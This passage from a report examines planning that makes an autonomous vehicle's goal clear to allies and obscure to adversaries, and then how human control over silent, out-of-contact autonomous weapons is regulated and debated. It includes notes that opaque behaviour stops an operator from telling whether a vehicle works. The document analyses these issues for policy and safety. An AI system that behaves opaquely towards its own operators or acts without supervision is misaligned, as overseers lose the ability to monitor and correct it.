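The formula assumes that the observer can see the whole path so far. Controlled-observability planning covers observers whose sensors give them less. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, describe such a problem with four main parts:

- a set of possible goals, which the observer knows;
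- the true goal, which the observer doesn't know;
- the actions available to the vehicle, and the state of the world that each one leads to;
- the observation that each action and resulting state produce, which may be the same for several different actions.

After each observation, the observer rules out every state that could not have produced it. A goal remains possible if at least one remaining state satisfies it. A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k goals remain possible at the end, and j-legible if at most j do. Unlike Dragan's score, these measures do not depend on how early the observer could have guessed the goal.

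Obfuscated plans tend to be longer because they include "time-wasting" actions. In one puzzle with four blocks, the shortest plan took six steps, while a plan that left an observer with three possible goals took 12. Across three sets of test problems, obfuscated plans averaged 9.3, 7.8 and 6.9 steps, compared with 6.9, 5.3 and 6.8 for legible ones. The extra actions also use energy and give an adversary more time to detect the vehicle.

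The researchers also demonstrated both kinds of plan in a laboratory kitchen, with a Fetch robot adding sugar to a cup. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracted a person by asking them to stir, then picked up an unlabelled container. To reveal it, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar.

### Four possible destinations

A vehicle may have to inform an ally and confuse an adversary at the same time. Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle could be going to any of four search areas in a bay. One is in the western half, and three are in the eastern half, in the north-east, east and south-east. It goes to the east area. The adversary's sensor shows only which half of the bay the vehicle is in, while an ally's sensor shows its position to within a mile.

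If n destinations are equally likely, an observer's uncertainty is log₂ n bits. Everyone who knows only the list of areas starts with 2 bits. Once the vehicle has arrived, the uncertainty depends on what each observer can see and already knows:

| Observer | Destinations still possible | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary with the coarse sensor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Ally with the fine sensor | 1 | 0 bits |
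| Ally with the coarse sensor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Ally with the coarse sensor, told before launch that the vehicle won't go to the north-east or south-east | 1 | 0 bits |

On any route, an ally with the adversary's sensor and no extra knowledge learns exactly what the adversary learns. Both start with the same possible states and rule out the same ones after each observation, so they end with the same list of goals. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, note that if both observers have the same sensor model, there is no balance to strike between informing the ally and hiding the goal from the adversary. They define this model broadly enough to include what observers know and have agreed beforehand, such as a movement that serves as a signal. The ally's advantage therefore has to come from a better view or an earlier agreement.

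The true destination also matters. If the vehicle were going to the western area, the coarse sensor would be enough to identify it on arrival, whatever detour the vehicle took.

Counting the remaining destinations can also make a plan look better than it is. If the adversary has reason to think the east area is 80% likely and the other two are 10% each, its uncertainty is only about 0.92 bits. Its best guess would be right 80% of the time, instead of the third of the time expected if all three were equally likely.

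### Plans for a friend and an enemy

To measure how well a plan separates the two observers, Kulkarni and colleagues use the goal difference:

(goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the ally) / (all possible goals − 1).

The four-destination example scores (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. A score of 1 means the ally knows the goal and the adversary has ruled nothing out.

In the paper's example, two factories hold two packages each, and a truck delivers two of the four. There are six possible pairs. The adversary can't tell the packages apart, while the ally can tell which factory each came from. If the truck takes both packages from one factory, the ally knows the pair, the adversary still has six possibilities, and the score is 1. If it takes one from each factory, the ally is left with four possibilities and the score falls to 0.4.

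The researchers found plans in two ways. Their integer program represents each action, state and observation at each step with variables that are either 0 or 1, then finds the plan with the largest goal difference for a fixed number of steps. Their heuristic search instead looks for any plan that leaves the adversary with at least k possible goals and the ally with at most j, trying the most promising actions first.

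The evaluation used 30 generated problems in each of six domains. In the three small domains (moving around an 8-by-8 grid, pushing a box and collecting cans for recycling), the integer program separated the observers best, while the search was faster and found shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored the observers was fastest but separated them worst.

The other three domains, block stacking and two kinds of delivery, were too complex for the integer program. The search achieved average goal differences of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. With five possible goals, this means the adversary was left with only about one to one and a half more possibilities than the ally. This separation was modest even though the researchers had given the ally a more detailed view, including some information about which objects the actions involved.

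A planner may have to make the vehicle's movements less clear to the ally in order to hide more from the adversary. For example, if the adversary could also detect the vehicle entering the east area, the vehicle might wait outside all three eastern areas, and the ally wouldn't know its destination until later.

### Observers in different places

Observers may have equally good sensors but see different parts of the route. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) gives each observer a visible region and a weight from −1 (determined adversary) to 1 (close ally). Its program, DUBIOUS, starts with a straight route and repeatedly tries random changes to it. The program favours routes that are legible where allies can see them. Where adversaries can see, it either steers the route towards a decoy or penalises crossing the region.

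In one simulation, an ally and an adversary could see partly overlapping areas in front of the goals. A straight route scored 0.44 for legibility to each. When the vehicle spent time in the ally's area and avoided the adversary's, the ally's score rose to 0.54 and the adversary's fell to 0, because the adversary never saw the vehicle. That is the best result for a vehicle whose presence must also stay secret. A decoy route took the vehicle briefly into the adversary's view and lowered the adversary's score only to 0.29.

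When one observer's region lay entirely inside the other's, the method could do little to favor the ally. With the adversary weighted four times as heavily as the ally, both scores were about 0.37. Reversing the weights raised them to 0.39 for the ally and 0.40 for the adversary. In both cases, the ally understood the movement less well than if the vehicle had gone straight.

### When the planner is wrong about the adversary

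All of these methods depend on knowing what the adversary can sense. In the four-destination example, the adversary with a coarse sensor can guess the destination correctly one time in three. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it secretly has a sensor as good as the ally's. The chance of a correct guess rises to

0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1 = 53%.

Planners can also overestimate the adversary. The vehicle then takes unnecessary detours and may become harder for its allies to understand.

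Even if the model of the sensors is correct, an adversary that has a copy of the planning software might discover the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that it could run the software once for each possible goal and see which run reproduces what it observed. To prevent this, they propose choosing one of k goals at random, planning for that one, and then finding a route to the true goal that produces the same observations. If the goals are independent, even an adversary with unlimited computing power can identify the true one with probability at most 1/k.

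Yammanuru and colleagues assume the observers stay still and the planner knows what they can see. They leave uncertain, moving and learning observers to future work. An adversary who sees the same feint several times may learn to recognise it, so they suggest the vehicle could update its model of the observer and switch to other decoys or to ambiguous routes. They also mention a planner by Nichols and colleagues that represents the observer as a trained neural network. This could capture habits that the formula misses, but only if the training examples resembled the real adversary.

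Yammanuru's tests were simulations, and the Fetch demonstration took place in a laboratory. They don't show how well the methods would work at sea, where currents push a vehicle off its route and nobody knows exactly what each observer has detected.

### When it is better to reveal nothing

Legible movement isn't always best, even without an adversary. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) studied people who shared a task with a robot but didn't know whether it was "capable" or "confused". An opaque robot behaves so that its partner can't tell which type it is.

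In one example, a person and a robot have five steps to reach one of two blocks together. The far block is worth two points and the near one is worth one, but a confused robot can move only towards the near block. If the person thinks there is only a 20% chance that the robot is capable, and they start fairly close to the near block, both types of robot do best to head for it, because the capable robot would lose too much time by showing that it could go further. In simulations, opaque behaviour was more often optimal when the task was short or people learned slowly from the robot's actions.

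The researchers then tested 43 people, 30 in an online driving task and 13 building towers of blocks with a robot arm. In both experiments, people scored higher on average with opaque robots than with transparent ones, but had no clear preference between them. The tower builders identified the robot's type correctly 48% of the time when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing, and 75% of the time when it was transparent. The opaque robot chose the same block whichever type it was, so its choice was predictable even though its type was hidden. This may have made it easier to work with.

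A hidden vehicle could use the same principle by moving identically whether or not it has found its target. The reconnaissance vehicle might stay in the search area for the third hour in either case, although this would use an hour's energy. Adversaries and allies who saw it stay would then learn nothing about what it had detected, and the operator could no longer infer a detection from its staying.

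Participants in Sagheb's study could accept not knowing the robot's type because they only needed to match its next move. An operator responsible for a vehicle also needs to know whether it is working properly, but cannot tell this from its movement if the vehicle moves the same way when "capable" as when "confused."

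## Human control while the vehicle is silent

An operator is responsible for what a vehicle does, even when the operator can't tell from its messages or movement whether it is working properly. Governments have tried to deal with this by setting rules for the operator's interface and for what a vehicle may do without new instructions. Most of these rules cover only armed vehicles.

### The American directive

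In 2012, the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets three requirements for the interface:

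- Trained operators must find it easy to understand, for example because it shows which actions they have to take and which the system will take.
- It must give them transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The directive sets no limit on the age of that feedback. A display showing a report clearly labelled as six hours old might comply, even though the operator knows nothing about what has happened since. Other requirements are easier to meet for a silent vehicle because they concern preparation. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and make sure they understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes.

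The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Asking for input means transmitting, so a vehicle that must stay hidden has to break off.

None of this applies to the reconnaissance vehicle as described so far, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. If someone armed it, the rules would depend on who chooses the targets:

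| Type of weapon | Who chooses the target | What changes when contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator chooses an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flotilla | The weapon can continue against that target, but the operator can't correct a mistake |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon chooses, and the operator can step in to stop it | The operator can no longer stop it |
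| Other autonomous | The weapon chooses once someone has activated it | Little, because the design doesn't depend on an operator stepping in |

A type of ship does not count as a specific group, so a vehicle sent to attack any frigate of a certain class would be autonomous. It could be semi-autonomous if it were sent to attack one known frigate.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives this for an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vehicle against objects, rather than people, don't need this approval. A weapon on a silent vehicle seems unlikely to qualify for that exemption, since no operator could step in, but the directive doesn't address the case directly.

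### The missing clause on lost contact

The 2012 version, which the U.S. Department of Defense has since cancelled, did deal directly with lost contact. If communications failed or deteriorated, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. For example, an aircraft that lost its link could finish an attack on a tank its operator had chosen, but could not choose another tank to attack.

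The 2023 directive has no equivalent clause. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still has some of the same effect, since a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would usually need senior approval. Officials could already approve autonomous weapons under the 2012 rules, so the change may make less difference than it first appears. But the old clause gave engineers something definite to test, because they could cut the link and see whether the weapon went after a target nobody had selected.

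Human Rights Watch welcomed one addition made in 2023, the requirement to limit attacks to a geographic area as well as a period of time. It criticised the removal of several references to "control" and pointed out that neither version defines the "appropriate" level of human judgement or states who decides it.

### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and called for a review every year. By early December there seemed to be no public report that the department had issued the update, although it could have done so without announcing it. The 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest public version.

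The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would rule out long periods of silence, since an operator can neither monitor a silent vehicle nor know when it needs correcting. But the memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could read the definition more loosely and accept monitoring only before and after a mission.

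Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary a week later, concerned that a rushed update might weaken existing safeguards. Gallego (2026) singled out the requirements that weapons stay within a geographic area and that people be able to stop them. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American access to its bases.

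NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg News report, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that anticipates AI systems initiating actions while people monitor them. According to the document, people currently initiate the actions. The difference matters for a vehicle under emission control because a person can initiate an action before launch, but nobody can monitor it during silence.

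A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. Horowitz (2025) makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* in response to officials and commentators, who often cite such a rule.

### Interfaces as one means of control

In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ioana Puscas treats the interface as one means of human control while a weapon is in use. Decisions made earlier, during design and training, also affect that control. A well-designed interface can help an operator understand a weapon and intervene, but it doesn't guarantee that they will have the time or understanding to do so.

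Puscas's approach helps to explain how emission control removes the interface as a means of control during the mission but leaves the earlier decisions in place. The main dispute about silent weapons, which governments have not settled, is whether those decisions provide enough human control.

Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the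 United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would matter especially for hidden vehicles, because their operators rely mostly on prediction. It could exclude some learned controllers, even ones that behaved well in every rehearsal.

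### Operators, investigators and the public

Operators need information while they can still act on it. Investigators need it to reconstruct what happened, but they can usually wait for it. The public needs to know what rules the armed forces have and whether they follow them, which seldom requires details of a particular mission.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, is organized around differences like these. It covers robots and software in general and was not written for weapons. Andreas Theodorou and Robert Wortham, who developed the ABOD3 plan viewer, contributed to it. The standard defines a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. A system can therefore score 4 for investigators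 and 1 for the public, and its designers can't hide the low score in an average.

The scale for users runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets | Can a silent vehicle's operator have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with examples | Yes, before launch |
| 2 | Interactive training in simulated situations | Yes, before launch |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | Only after the mission, or if the vehicle transmits |
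| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | Yes, from a copy of the software ashore |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs | No |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, shows that silence can remove some of an operator's abilities and leave others, which a lower score alone would not show. An operator who can no longer ask the vehicle "what did you just do?" may still be able to ask a copy of it "what would you do if?". The copy's answer is only as good as the operator's description of the situation. If the real vehicle has a faulty sonar that nobody ashore knows about, the copy will answer as if the sonar worked.

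At the higher levels for accident investigators, a recorder stores the system's decisions and the reasons for them, as well as its inputs and outputs. A hidden vehicle can reach these levels if its log survives.

### What secrecy delays and what it prevents

Emission control delays information until the vehicle returns or can transmit safely. Officials can then release the information or keep it secret, for years or permanently.

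For an operator, getting information late can be as bad as being refused it, because the mission may already be over. The same delay matters much less to investigators, provided that they have the log and permission to read it, such as a security clearance for a secret mission. Even with a clearance, they can never get the evidence if the vehicle sinks, explodes, erases its log or never recorded the relevant data.

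Secrecy can permanently keep some information from the public. A vehicle's position is sensitive for hours or days, so officials could eventually disclose most routes. Its sensor range and decision rules may stay sensitive for as long as similar vehicles are in service. A government may also refuse to admit that a mission took place. The owner of a fishing boat that collided with a hidden vehicle might then never learn what had hit it.

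None of this explains why the Pentagon discloses so little about how it applies its own directive. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. According to Human Rights Watch, when people from civil society asked about this in 2023, an official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. An adversary would learn very little about any vehicle from the number of reviews, approvals and waivers in a year.

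Some of the rules are also not public. The 2026 memorandum provides for a classified annex. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. People outside government therefore can't judge whether a commander followed the unpublished rules.

Allies need to know more about a vehicle than the public does, but less than its operator. Gallego asked whether, and how regularly, the United States briefs its allies when it fields autonomous weapons in their territory or moves them through it. An ally with ships nearby has a practical reason to know a vehicle's limits, even if it can't know the vehicle's position.

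### Crewed fighters with uncrewed partners

Uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters depend least on silence. The US Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and its first two prototypes flew in August and October 2025. Anduril, which makes one of the prototypes, says its aircraft carries out a mission plan without anyone holding a stick and throttle, and returns to land when an operator presses a button. In a separate demonstration that General Atomics announced in November 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed MQ-20 jet from a tablet in the cockpit.

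The pilot therefore gives instructions through a screen and leaves the flying to software. People set the mission plan and the available commands beforehand. The companies don't explain in their announcements what the pilot would see if the link failed, or what the aircraft would then be allowed to do with a weapon.

An October 2026 memorandum directs the Army to speed up the fielding of autonomous reconnaissance and of teams of crewed and uncrewed systems by the 2028 financial year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

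### Large submarines and surface vessels

Large uncrewed submarines spend much longer out of contact. *Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* (US Government Accountability Office, 2022) describes plans for one of them, the US Navy's Orca, to lay mines. On such a mission, people would decide before launch where to lay the mines and which route the submarine should take. Its operators would learn whether it had succeeded from a short report or after its return.

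The Navy doesn't appear to have published how often Orca reports or what its operators see. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so its limits on choosing targets may not apply to the weapons Orca leaves behind. Those weapons could stay in place long after the submarine has left.

Surface vessels can keep a link open more easily. In 2021, the US Defense Department announced that the uncrewed ship Nomad had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, 98% of the way in autonomous mode. That percentage measures how seldom people took over, but not how well its supervisors understood what the ship was doing or whether they could have followed it without the link.

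### Ukrainian drones that finish without a link

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their video link in the last part of the flight, because of jamming or because they are flying low behind a hill. Some therefore carry software that can follow a target on its own. The operator watches live video, marks a vehicle on the screen and lets the software steer. If the video then cuts out, the drone continues towards whatever it has locked on to.

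In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These estimates come from wartime experience, not a controlled trial.

When a drone loses contact only on its final approach to a target, the operator can make the most important decision with current information. If the drone flies the last 500 metres out of contact at 20 metres per second, the gap lasts 25 seconds. A person could step in front of the target in that time, but most of what the operator saw will still be true. By contrast, the operator of a reconnaissance submarine may be relying on information that is weeks old.

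The drone also destroys its record when it explodes. Unless a second drone films the attack, investigators may be unable to tell whether the software kept tracking the vehicle that the operator had marked or switched to another one nearby. There seem to be no public data on how often such software switches targets.

### Can limits set in advance count as control?

Supporters of advance limits argue that a person controls a weapon by deciding where, when and against what it may be used. On this view, an operator who sends a vehicle to one stretch of water for one hour, with permission to act against one kind of ship, has made the decisions that matter. Soldiers already work this way with missiles that find their own way to a target after launch. Supporters consider contact useful but not essential, because a silent vehicle that stays within its limits is carrying out its operator's decision.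 The directive's requirements on time and area fit this argument well.

The opposing view is that control requires current knowledge and a chance to intervene. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is the right word because it covers both the judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A person who can't reach the vehicle can't act on a new judgement, even if their earlier one was sound. The White House's definition of controllability, which includes monitoring and corrective action, is close to this position.

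Many proposals combine limits on use with human supervision. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends limits on targets, duration, area and the situations in which a weapon may be used, for example only where there are no civilians. It also recommends supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether strict enough limits can make up for missing supervision.

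### When a civilian vessel enters the area

Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle is unarmed and silent, and a ferry enters its search area 100 minutes after launch. The plan requires the vehicle to stay at least a mile from every ship, remain inside the area and leave by the end of the third hour. If it recognises the ferry, it continues searching, but if it mistakes the ferry for its target, it spends the third hour watching the ferry and may miss the target.

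With up-to-date information, the operator could have corrected that mistake. But the limits keep its consequences small, and before launch the operator accepted the risk of losing an hour. For this mission, limits set in advance seem to give the operator enough control, as long as the vehicle can detect ships well enough to keep its distance.

Now suppose the vehicle is armed and may attack one class of warship in that area during that hour. Planners had good reason to expect no civilian vessels there. If the software has a 5% chance of mistaking any civilian vessel for a target, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake with n civilian vessels present is

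1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance is zero with no civilian vessels, 5% with the ferry and 40% with ten fishing boats. The vehicle has obeyed all its limits on area, time and target type, which haven't changed. But the operator doesn't know that the situation that made those limits acceptable has changed.

Planners could add a rule that if the briefing predicted one ship and the vehicle detects two, it must break off without trying to decide which is which. This would be safer than a rule against attacking when the vehicle detects a civilian vessel, because a vehicle that has mistaken the ferry for a warship may not detect any civilian vessel. The rule based on the number of ships would still fail if the ferry were the only ship there.

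The vehicle could also break silence and ask the operator. This might ruin a reconnaissance mission, but an attack will probably reveal the vehicle anyway, so asking first gives away less than it seems to. The main risks are that the request warns the target or that the target leaves before the answer arrives.

An operator can have some control even if the vehicle never transmits. The operator could broadcast a coded permission that expires after a set time, such as 15 minutes, and the vehicle would attack only while it held a valid one. An operator who learned from shipping data that a ferry had changed course would stop sending permissions, and the vehicle would lose its authority to attack without having to receive or acknowledge a new order. If an adversary jammed the broadcasts, the vehicle would not attack after its last permission expired. The ferry could still be in danger for up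 to 15 minutes after the last permission, and a small boat that doesn't report its position might never appear in the operator's data.
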